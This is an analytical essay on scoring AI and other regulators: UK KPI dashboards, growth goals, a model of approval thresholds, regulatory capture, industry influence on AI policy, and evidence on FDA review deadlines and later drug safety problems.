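# Measuring how well AI regulators perform without rewarding leniency

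## Who oversees AI and how these bodies are scored today

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) through public bodies, each of which answers to a minister, a parliament, an audit office or its own board. Those who hold a regulator to account usually judge its work by a set of performance measures. The easiest to collect are how fast the regulator decides cases and how satisfied the regulated companies are, but both can improve when the regulator approves more cases. People who assess drug, bank and aviation regulators faced this problem long before AI, and much of the evidence comes from those fields.

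### Two kinds of body

Sectoral regulators, which each cover one field such as medicines, banking or aviation, oversee much of the AI in use today. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), for example, regulates medicines, medical devices and blood for transfusion. Software that helps to diagnose patients counts as a medical device. The agency licenses products, inspects factories and watches for problems after sale, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Regulator dashboard*. It can refuse an authorisation or order a recall. Some sectoral regulators can also issue fines, such as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, including the data that companies use to train and run AI.

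An AI safety institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without power to block a release. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a survey by the think tank IAPS, describes the early institutes in Japan, the UK and the US as technical bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The institutes test, for instance, whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. No company applies to them for a licence, so the most common measures of regulatory performance can't be used to score them.

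### Inputs, outputs, outcomes and two kinds of mistake

Suppose a company wants to sell software that reads chest X-rays and flags possible lung cancer. The regulator spends staff hours, money and expertise on the case; these are its inputs. Its outputs are what it produces with them: a decision on the software, an inspection, a page of guidance. An outcome is what then happens to the people the regulator protects, here the patients whose tumours the software catches or misses. (In Britain, private organisations that the MHRA designates, known as approved bodies, certify the riskier devices, while the MHRA supervises them and polices the market. The example leaves that layer out.)

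A throughput measure scores the regulator on how many cases it decides or how quickly, such as the days between the company's application and the answer. A satisfaction measure scores the regulator on what regulated companies say about dealing with it. The X-ray company might give its case officer four out of five in a survey, for example. An outcome measure scores the regulator on what happened to the people it protects, such as the rate of missed cancers in hospitals that bought the software. Processing times and survey marks are ready within weeks, but missed cancers can take years to come to light, and somebody has to look for them.

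The regulator can make two kinds of error. If the software overlooks tumours on scans from older machines and the regulator approves it anyway, that is a false approval, which means the regulator has let through a product, firm or model that it should have stopped or changed. If the software works well and the regulator rejects it, or delays it for a year over paperwork, that is a false refusal. Both errors harm patients. Leniency means accepting more false approvals than the regulator's legal purpose warrants. Some are warranted, because an agency that never let a flawed device through would almost certainly be keeping out many good ones. Leniency can come from regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry's actions or influence steadily bend regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry. It can also arise without lobbying if the regulator's own targets encourage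 it.

Quick measures reveal little about how well an agency performs. In a hypothetical group of 100 devices, ten have a serious flaw. A careful agency takes 200 days to review each device, stops eight of the ten flawed ones and wrongly rejects five sound ones. A lenient agency approves all 100 in 60 days. The lenient agency is faster, has happier applicants and makes no false refusals. It does worse only on false approvals, with ten against the careful agency's two, but nobody knows those numbers on the day of the decision.

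### The UK dashboard

Current practice is easy to inspect in the UK because the government publishes the key performance indicators (KPIs) of 16 regulators in one place, though none of the 16 is an AI safety institute. The Department for Business and Trade launched this quarterly dashboard on 21 October 2025. The department expects the regulators to publish their indicators, test with businesses whether these are relevant and accurate, and ask for feedback. At the launch, ministers promised that the public could scrutinise regulators too, but they gave businesses the leading role. *Growth placed at the heart of regulators’ remit*, a UK government press release, said companies would be able to review regulators' performance and "give direct feedback to government".

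Speed is the most common measure. In the second edition of the UK government's *Key Regulator KPIs* dashboard, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) reports the share of applications it handled within a set number of days for each of thirteen licensing and registration services. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, reports how many cases it closed within the legal deadline. Satisfaction measures are fewer but easy to find. The CAA's customers gave it an average of 3.3 out of 5 in the latest quarter. The Financial Conduct Authority publishes what firms think of its contact centre. The Health and Safety Executive surveys the companies it has inspected, and 97% found the inspection efficient and the time it took appropriate.

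Throughput measures do not appear to favour approval. One of the MHRA's indicators covers decisions to "grant, vary or refuse" manufacturing and distribution authorisations, and a prompt refusal scores the same as a prompt approval. The Prudential Regulation Authority also counts applications that firms withdraw. Such figures do not measure whether the decisions were right.

Other regulators on the same dashboard do report outcomes for the public. By the third quarter of 2025/26, the Environment Agency had stopped 103 high-risk illegal waste sites, against a target of 62, and had better protected 47,622 properties from flooding since April 2024. It had brought 76% of non-compliant sewage treatment works back into compliance, short of its 90% target. The dashboard shows these figures beside the agency's permit times. It decided 47% of applications in its slowest permit category on time, against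 a target of 55%. The Food Standards Agency publishes the share of raw milk samples that fail because of harmful bacteria, which was 7% in England and Wales in the latest quarter. Natural England reports the area of land under protection.

These measures are better for this purpose but have some flaws. Flood protection comes more from the Environment Agency's work on flood defences than from its work as a regulator, and a count of closed waste sites doesn't show how many remain open. Still, the agency's page shows speed and public results side by side, so a reader can see whether one improves while the other declines.

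The UK government's pages of indicators for the MHRA and the ICO, which both oversee AI, look different. The table sorts these indicators, counting the MHRA's two-part indicator on scientific advice as one.

| What the indicator records | MHRA | ICO |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken, or the age of open cases | 8 | 13 |
| Awareness and opinion, from surveys | 0 | 5 |
| Verdicts of an ombudsman or tribunal | 0 | 2 |
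| Organisations' response to audit advice | 0 | 2 |
| The regulator's own finances | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 23 |

All eight of the MHRA's indicators concern time, and none is specific to AI. The one most closely related to patient safety is the share of adverse incident reports that the agency processes within 24 hours, which was 97% over the year against a target of 90%. Fast processing matters because unprocessed reports cannot be used to warn anyone. But the page does not record how many reports led to a recall, how often the agency refused a product, or whether patients came to harm from products it had let through, although the MHRA does work on all of these questions.

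Several of the ICO's thirteen time measures track service to the public, so they need a more generous reading. The ICO aims to respond to 90% of complaints about the use of personal data within six months. It managed 98% in the third quarter of 2024/25 and 52% a year later. Complainants will have felt that decline, but a scorecard limited to outcomes might have missed it. Two of the five survey measures are based on questions to the public about their rights and about the ICO. The other three are based on questions to organisations that hold personal data, including whether the ICO's work reduces their compliance costs (34% agreed). The verdicts of the ombudsman and the tribunal are useful for a different reason, which is that neither the ICO nor the companies it regulates decide them. None of the 23 indicators measures how many people had their data misused.

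### Growth goals and ministerial reviews

In 2026 the government also set growth goals for 2026/27, which describe how regulators should support the economy. The Department of Health and Social Care published *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) economic growth goals* (2026) on 8 July, and the UK government's *Growth Goals 26/27* collects the goals in one place. The ICO has no growth goals yet, and the Financial Conduct Authority works under separate arrangements.

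Some of the MHRA's goals repeat its speed targets, such as deciding 95% of national medicines licences within 210 days. A new goal is to launch a regulatory framework meant to make the UK the best place to develop and launch AI for healthcare. The agency will measure the framework's success by the number of AI medical devices that reach the UK market, through domestic routes or reliance on foreign approvals. The same text refers to "fast, safe and trusted adoption of AI" but includes no measure of how those devices perform once they are in hospitals. The count would therefore rise by one whether the agency let in a good product or the faulty X-ray software.

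The CAA's goal for drones goes further. It aims to make flights beyond the pilot's line of sight routine for hospitals, emergency services, surveyors and delivery companies, and asks the CAA for a coordinated approach that "maximises the likelihood of approvals". The phrase comes from a passage about predictable timelines and helping operators navigate the requirements, which makes it less startling for a safety regulator than it is alone. The accompanying explanation also refers to drones and other aircraft sharing airspace safely. A neighbouring goal, on Heathrow, explicitly ties the CAA's support for expansion to its statutory responsibilities, and high safety standards remain the first item in its remit. On a charitable reading, applicants who understand the rules will send in better applications, so more of them will deserve approval. But a higher approval rate could also mean that the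 CAA had lowered its standards, and it is impossible to tell which from the rate alone.

Ministers discuss each regulator's results with it in performance reviews. They had held nine of the first 16 reviews by October 2025, according to *Regulating for growth* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. By July 2026 they had completed the first round and moved to two reviews a year, according to the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026). The government's *Regulator Sponsorship Charter* (2026) lists what departments should draw on in these reviews: the dashboard KPIs, the regulator's delivery of its duties, its contribution to growth and the views of outside stakeholders. The charter also asks for "outcome-focused KPIs" that encourage a balance between growth, risk and protection. Few of the indicators the MHRA now uses fit that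 description.

In January 2026 the National Audit Office reported that although the government wanted regulators to become less averse to risk, the Treasury and the business department had not asked other departments to state how much risk their regulators should accept. It gave the example of mortgages, where looser affordability rules help more people to buy a home but also mean that more of them may lose it. Until somebody states the acceptable level of risk, an assessor cannot tell whether a given number of false approvals reflects leniency or policy. The charter of July 2026 partly addresses this by asking departments to consider when they can give steers on "acceptable risk thresholds".

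### The government's reasons

In its March 2025 Action Plan, *New approach to ensure regulators and regulation support growth*, the UK government argued for this regime as a way to hold regulators accountable for delay and cost. Businesses had complained of complex rules and unpredictable decisions. Politicians and regulators had an incentive to avoid criticism when something went wrong, which the government argued had made the whole system too cautious. In the terms used above, officials fear false approvals and have little reason to fear false refusals. The plan cites studies that put the cost of red tape as high as 3–4% of national income, around £70 billion. The government therefore asks regulators to publish time limits for authorisations, report how well they keep to them and test the limits with industry.

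These measures have merit. A company cannot take its application to a rival regulator, so a published deadline is one of its few protections against an idle one. When the product is a good cancer detector, delay also harms patients. But the measures leave out the views of patients whose X-rays the software will read next year, because they have no application pending and receive no survey. The UK government's earlier *Growth Duty Performance Framework* (2024) says regulators should provide "a better and more efficient service to their customers", who are presumably the regulated businesses.

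The policy has continued under a new Chancellor, John Healey, who kept up the campaign against delay in HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). In November the government restored a central unit, the Better Regulation Executive, to oversee a 25% cut in the administrative burden on business, worth £5.6 billion a year, according to Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026). Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026) reports that by July the UK government had identified only about £2 billion of net annual savings, and that in June a committee of MPs had complained that the two lead departments lacked a "robust plan". The National Audit Office could not conclude whether the regulators' changes had made a material difference to growth, the outcome the regime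 exists to produce, because the departments did not have the data.

Anyone reading or writing such a scorecard can check whether each score would rise if the regulator only became easier to satisfy. The Environment Agency will not close more illegal waste sites by being lenient with their operators. The ICO's audit figures are more doubtful, because organisations accepted 98% of its recommendations in full or in part, and milder recommendations would also raise that number. The count of AI medical devices on the market would plainly rise if the MHRA asked for less evidence.

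## How a score changes a regulator's decisions

Scoring a regulator by the number of devices it approves gives it a reason to approve doubtful ones. How much this changes its decisions depends on the size of the reward and on the pressures the regulator already faces.

### A simple approval rule

In the X-ray example, let p be the examiner's estimate, based on the evidence, of the chance that the software is unsafe. Approval brings patients a benefit B if the software is safe and a loss L if it is unsafe. Refusal leaves patients where they were, which counts as zero. The average net benefit of approval is therefore (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive when p is below B/(B + L). Above this cut-off, approval does more harm than good on average.

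Suppose a false approval does nine times as much harm as a sound approval does good, so that B = 1 and L = 9. The cut-off is 1/10, so the regulator should approve anything with less than a 10% chance of being unsafe.

Now suppose each approval also earns the regulator some credit, s, whether or not the product proves safe. The credit might be a better survey mark or progress towards a growth goal. If the regulator weighs this credit alongside the public's interest, it gains from approving whenever (1 − p)B − pL + s is above zero, so its cut-off rises to (B + s)/(B + L). With s = 1, the cut-off doubles from 0.10 to 0.20.

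On average, the extra approvals do more harm than good. Of 100 products that each have a 15% chance of being unsafe, about 85 will be safe and 15 unsafe. Approving them all brings a benefit of 85 and a loss of 135, so the public is 50 worse off. The regulator earns 100 in credit, which outweighs that loss in its own calculation. It still approves a product with a 2% risk and refuses one with a 60% risk, so an assessor who samples only clear cases will see nothing wrong.

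Pressure can also make a regulator too cautious. When a product fails in public, the regulator faces headlines, hearings and perhaps a new chief executive. If a public failure brings extra blame of 10 on top of the loss of 9, and there is no credit for approving, the cut-off falls to 1/(1 + 19), or 0.05. The regulator now refuses products with a 7% risk. Approving 100 of those would have brought a benefit of 93 and a loss of 63, so the public misses out on a net benefit of 30.

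The numbers are invented, and no regulator knows B and L exactly. But somebody has to estimate them, because they determine how much risk is acceptable. The National Audit Office found that the UK government had not asked departments to decide how much risk to accept.

### The case that regulators are already too cautious

Regulators hear far more about false approvals than about false refusals. A patient harmed by a bad drug has a doctor who may report it and perhaps a lawyer, but one who dies because a good drug arrived two years late may never have heard of it. Many economists think this imbalance makes regulators too strict. If they are right, rewarding speed and approval may correct an existing bias.

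The best-known evidence comes from a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman of a 1962 US law that required proof that a new drug worked before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could approve it. Peltzman compared his estimate of what consumers gained from the removal of ineffective drugs with the value of effective drugs that never reached the market, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile of Peltzman, reports that the law and the FDA's procedures halved the number of new drugs each year without making ineffective drugs any less common, at a net cost of $300–400 million a year in avoidable sickness and death.

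The finding about ineffective drugs is the most damaging. If they were as common among new drugs after 1962 as before, the law had kept out roughly the same share of good drugs as bad ones, and the FDA had become stricter without getting better at telling them apart.

A 1985 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the number of innovative new drugs fell from an average of 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year after 1965. This before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall the law caused, because science and the drug business were also changing. A 1977 essay in the magazine *Regulation* conceded that there was "no obvious way to decide" whether the FDA was too quick to approve drugs or too quick to reject them. It also said that policymakers gave an "exceedingly chilly reception" to people who tried to find out.

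*Peltzman Revisited* describes two cases from this century in which the FDA became easier to satisfy. After 2017, lower barriers for generic drugs led to more competitors and lower prices, and the benefit to consumers outweighed the harm to innovation. The accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The vaccine case is strong evidence that delay can do great harm, but weaker evidence of a general bias, because B is very large in a pandemic, so the right cut-off is higher than usual and even an unbiased regulator would have moved faster.

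The approval rule provides the strongest version of this argument. With both the blame of 10 and the credit of 1, the cut-off is (1 + 1)/(1 + 19), or 0.10, which is where it should be. In general, if D is the extra blame for a disaster, a credit of s = BD/(B + L) cancels its effect on the cut-off. Removing the speed and approval targets from such a regulator would make its decisions worse.

Blame varies between products, but a target usually treats them alike. A drone that falls on a crowd makes the news, while a cancer detector that misses slightly more tumours than a radiologist would may never attract blame, because nobody can tell which patients it failed. The same credit of 1 moves the cut-off to 0.20 if there is no extra blame, but if the blame is 30, the cut-off is 2/40, or 0.05. A single approval target can therefore leave a regulator too strict about highly visible risks and too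 lenient about less visible ones. Much of the AI now going into hospitals and banks probably carries less visible risks.

### Closing files and looking for faults

Speed targets that a prompt refusal also meets, such as the MHRA's deadlines, don't reward approval, so they add no s to the rule. They can still lead to worse decisions by limiting how thoroughly the examiner investigates, which affects the examiner's estimate of p.

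*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. In its opening example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may work harder at the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. One teacher in South Carolina went further in 1989 and gave pupils the answers. Rewarding one task therefore both encourages effort and affects how people divide their attention among their tasks.

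Their simplest proof concerns a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. The builder has limited energy to divide between the two and is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee. Without a bonus for speed, the builder doesn't mind how that work is divided and will follow the owner's wishes. With a bonus, only the hours spent on speed earn extra, so the builder puts all the effort into speed. If a house finished without attention to detail is worthless to the owner, even a small bonus ruins the job, and the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for speed.

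A regulator's examiner has to both close files and find faults. The head of the agency can count closed files every week, but the statistics don't include the faults that the examiner misses. If the agency rewards only closed files, the examiner will spend less time looking for faults.

An examiner who applies the correct cut-off but has too little time to investigate can approve flawed devices or refuse sound ones. Suppose 100 devices arrive and eight have a serious flaw. An examiner with no time to investigate knows only that the average risk is 8%, which is below the cut-off of 10%, and so approves them all. With B = 1 and L = 9, the public gains 92 and loses 72, a net benefit of 20. An examiner with enough time finds six of the eight flawed devices and approves the other 94, including two flawed ones, for a net benefit of 74. If 12 of the 100 devices had a flaw, the hurried examiner would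 face an average risk above the cut-off and should refuse them all, including 88 sound devices.

In theory, rewarding speed can still be worthwhile. When the employer can measure speed exactly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward reduces to B₁ − B₂k. B₁ is the value of a little more effort on closing files, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on finding faults, and k is how much fault-finding the examiner gives up for each extra unit of file-closing. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 3 and k is 0.2, the best reward is 0.4, so the agency should reward speed to some extent. If k is 0.5, the result is −0.5, and the agency should not reward speed at all. When doing more of one task makes the other easier, k is negative and the case for rewarding speed is stronger. Better software for reading applications might have that effect if it saved time and also drew attention to gaps in the evidence.

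An assessor therefore needs to know what examiners give up when they work faster. The examiners' pay may not matter much, since a target can put pressure on a public regulator through its budget, its reputation or a meeting with the minister. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that it can help to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. In a regulator, one team could have a deadline for checking that applications are complete, while another looked for faults without a deadline.

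### What counts as capture

Nobody in these examples has bribed or lobbied the regulator, but people who see a lenient agency tend to suspect capture, and economists have given them some reason to. Stigler (1971) treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. He argued that industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His article became the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that it never used the phrase.

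Stigler thought researchers could work out the real purpose of a regulation by looking at who gained and who lost. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this method because almost any rule makes somebody better off. An industry may benefit by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also suits the industry.

Carpenter and Moss count a shift towards the industry as capture only if it is consistent or repeated and comes about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest required, in terms that critics could disprove, and show that policy moved away from that and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

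Few accusations of capture meet that standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of federal railway regulation. Olney wrote that the new commission satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision, but that the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer expected the commission to do.

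Leniency alone is not enough to show that a regulator has been captured. It may come from too few staff, a minister's instructions or a badly chosen target. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that the characteristics of supervisory staff, as well as capture, helped to explain why some US banking supervisors were more lenient than others. A strict regulator may also be captured. Stigler's classic examples included occupational licences, which protect established workers by keeping newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when an industry obtains weaker rules or enforcement.

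They admit that their high standard may miss some real cases. This matters less to an assessor than it might seem, because correcting leniency does not require proof of who caused it. The correction does require a measure of the public interest, and Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the purposes that the legislature wrote into law.

### Shared outlook and survey marks

An industry can also influence officials without offering them anything. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes how this may have happened among US bank regulators before 2008. Officials are more likely to accept a view from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social circle. In 2010, staff of the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive mistook an employee of the bank's regulator for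 one of them. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Kwak supports the argument with experiments. Members of the Swiss military trusted people from their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another study, researchers gave some participants a "star", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and other players then offered those participants more money in a bargaining game. These experiments show that group membership and status affect how people treat each other, but Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that either one changed a particular decision about banks.

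One of Kwak's cases shows why. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that only the law of South Dakota, where the card business was based, applied to them. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. The rule looks like a favour to the bank, but an official could have sincerely believed that sparing banks fifty different sets of rules would make credit cheaper.

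A satisfaction score can tilt decisions toward approval in the same way, even if the industry has no contact with the officials who make them. Suppose approved applicants give the regulator an average of 4 out of 5 and refused applicants give it 2. If the regulator approves 80% of applications, it scores 3.6. If it approves 90%, it scores 3.8, even though the service is no better. A manager who wants a higher score at the next ministerial review may ask staff to be more helpful. Much of that help may be good, such as clearer guidance. But staff also learn that a refusal lowers the score, and they begin to count the credit s in their decisions.

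Leniency that comes from a scorecard is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the industry has done nothing to bring it about. It would start to become capture if companies realised that their survey answers mattered and gave low marks to punish refusals, or if they lobbied to have the survey introduced. The distinction affects the remedy, because stricter rules on gifts and on jobs in industry would do little about this kind of leniency, whereas the government can change a scorecard fairly easily. An assessor should therefore check the regulator's targets before looking for someone to blame.

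### Industry influence on AI policy

AI regulators are poorly placed to resist industry influence because they depend on companies for much of what they know. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources all make regulatory capture more likely, so new AI rules carry this risk from the start. A policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, adds that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more. Borrowing staff from industry would build expertise but raise worries about officials moving back and forth between regulators and companies.

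For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts on AI policy, mostly in the US, about how companies influence it. The table lists the channels of influence that came up most often.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
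| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared weak rules or none, rather than the rules against newcomers that Stigler had in mind. Most also did not think companies had already captured US AI policy. The experts gave Wei and colleagues 14 different goals for regulation. This makes capture hard to diagnose, because people who disagree about the public interest will also disagree about whether policy has moved away from it. The sample was small and included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and the interviews took place almost three years ago.

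In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted the methods of influence into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. They call the situation an emergency but state that their study does not measure how much capture occurs. Some of what they count would fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition, because one of their largest categories includes breaches of privacy, copyright and labour law, which a company can commit without influencing the body that enforces the law.

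Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether companies overwhelm US agencies with technical material. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations supplied more research and legal sources. They found little support for the idea that companies can capture an agency through the information in public comments alone. Their data did not include what companies said in private meetings, which may matter more.

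This work gives good reason to think AI companies have a great deal of influence over how governments discuss and write rules. It provides much less evidence about individual decisions, such as whether a regulator approved a product it should have refused. Influence over the rules can still affect those decisions indirectly, through the choice of performance measures. The UK government asks regulators to test their indicators with businesses, and a company could reasonably prefer a measure of whether the regulator meets its deadlines to a count of the faults it missed.

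### A regulator that abuses its power

Protecting a regulator from industry has its own risk, because officials may use their power for other ends. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that capture by the regulated industry is far from the only danger of a single government AI regulator. If AI automates much knowledge work, it will threaten many established interests, and some may want the regulator to hold AI back. Officials could also delay a company because its owner had criticised the government, or use a pending application to extract a concession.

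In 2002, the economist Simeon Djankov and colleagues compared the rules for starting a business across countries and concluded that politicians and bureaucrats appeared to be the main beneficiaries of strict ones. Carpenter and Moss object that the study allowed for only two possibilities, regulation that serves the public and regulation that does not, and relied on highly aggregated data. A claim that a strict regulator is corrupt should also require proof, because the regulator may instead be afraid of blame or simply right.

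An assessor cannot tell these explanations apart from the approval rule alone. If officials gain 0.5 from each refusal, the cut-off falls from 0.10 to 0.05, just as it did when they feared a disaster. The assessor would have to check whether similar products received similar answers, whether the regulator gave reasons and how often appeals succeeded. Surveys of companies help because applicants are often the first to notice unequal treatment. A low mark from a refused company means little by itself, but it deserves attention if a rival with equally strong evidence won approval.

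## What review deadlines did to drug approval

For more than thirty years, the FDA has had published targets for how quickly it reviews drugs. It has approved hundreds of new drugs in that time, and researchers have checked which ones later caused problems. Drug approval is therefore one of the best sources of evidence on whether an agency that decides faster also decides worse, though the answer is still disputed.

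### The bargain of 1992

From the 1970s to the 1990s, the FDA's critics complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the drugs it rejected. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Under the act, drug companies paid fees when they applied, and the FDA spent the money on reviews and in return aimed to finish most of them within a fixed time.

*Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) describes the review goals that two laws set for the FDA. The 1992 act gave the agency until 1997 to reach the point of acting on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six. A drug counts as a priority if patients have no satisfactory alternative or if it is a significant improvement on existing products. The second law, passed in 1997, shortened the standard goal to ten months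 in stages ending in 2002 and kept the six-month goal for priority applications.

Like the MHRA's deadlines, these goals count a prompt refusal the same as a prompt approval, so any harm would come from reviewers having too little time to look for faults.

The goals mattered to the FDA because the fee law expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and the FDA risked losing the money if it missed its goals. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA was spending on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who helped write the definition of capture used above, thinks reputation matters more than money in any single case. As a deadline approaches, investors, financial analysts and patient groups press for an answer, Carpenter explained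 in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*. Carpenter and Justin Grimmer built a mathematical model in which errors grow faster than the penalty for lateness, so that doubling the penalty could quadruple the error.

The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But the fees also paid for more staff. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. A larger staff can shorten reviews without anybody hurrying, so the drop does not show how much pressure the deadlines put on reviewers.

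### Approvals pile up before the deadline

Better evidence comes from the timing of individual approvals. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, the paper estimated the approval hazard, or how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting. It adjusted for FDA staff size and for which large company had applied.

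For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the approval hazard in the sixth month was about eight times as high as in the fourth and nearly twelve times as high as in the eighth. Before the deadlines existed, the hazard was lower in the sixth month than in either of the other two.

Standard drugs followed a similar pattern. When the deadline was 12 months, approvals peaked in the twelfth month and had clearly fallen by the fourteenth. After Congress changed the deadline to ten months in 1997, the peak moved to the tenth month. The drop in approvals after the new deadline was weaker and could be due to chance. But the change in when approvals peaked is hard to explain without the deadline.

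This bunching shows that the deadline changed when the FDA made its decisions, but it does not show that any one approval was wrong. A reviewer who would have finished in month 14 may have skipped a week of analysis to finish in month 12, or may only have started the review sooner. Another reviewer may have finished in month nine and signed the approval in month 12 because nobody needed it earlier. All three cases would add an approval to the same peak, but only the skipped analysis would put patients at risk.

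Carpenter and colleagues make a similar point with an example from teaching. If a dean limits professors to 30 minutes for each term paper, those who already take 15 minutes will grade as they did before. The limit can affect only the professors who used to take more than 30 minutes, and someone would still have to check whether their grades had become less accurate.

### Safety problems after approval

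One rough measure of how good drug approval decisions were is the number of safety problems that came to light afterward. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at any other time. In the figures first published, 14% of the near-deadline drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, compared with 3% of the others.

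The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. Its economist Clark Nardinelli wrote to the journal, and the agency pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black box warnings but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records, and he released the raw data with a 151-page memo.

KFF Health News reported that, in the corrected analysis of drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs had a severe problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The odds of a severe problem were therefore about 3.4 times as high for near-deadline drugs, down from about 5.3 times in the first version of the figures. With so few drugs, the corrected figures are compatible with a true odds ratio from roughly 1.5 to 8.

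The 2012 paper analysed 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006, adjusting for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, the year, the company's earlier approvals and the number of drugs already available for the same disease. The table compares near-deadline approvals with the rest. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors.

| Event after approval | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | 95% range |
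|---|---|---|
| New black box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The figure for withdrawals is the most alarming and the least reliable. Safety withdrawals are rare, so a handful of drugs can change the estimate a lot, and a range from 1.5 to 32 leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. The result for discontinued dosage forms could easily be due to chance, and companies often drop a form because it sells badly.

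All these comparisons share a weakness, because nobody assigned drugs to the last two months at random. The FDA may approve simple drugs early and take until the deadline over difficult ones, which would have caused more problems whenever they were approved. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn looked for signs of this and found that near-deadline drugs were no more likely than the others to be the first of their kind or to treat diseases that put many people in hospital. In 2012 Carpenter and colleagues also matched near-deadline drugs with similar ones that the FDA had approved at other times. None of their checks produced a statistically significant result in the opposite direction. But matching can only account for recorded differences, and the data do not include reviewers' private doubts about a drug.

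### The dispute over the data

Nardinelli returned to the question with Schick and Lanthier in *Time Enough for Safety*. They report that the 2012 paper left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors. After they cleaned the data and added the variables they considered plausible, the link between review deadlines and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

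This is a serious objection, but it does not show that deadlines are harmless. With events this rare, an analysis can easily miss a real effect, and adding variables makes the estimate less precise. Both sides also had something to defend, since Nardinelli was an economist at the agency whose decisions were in question and Carpenter had already published the finding twice.

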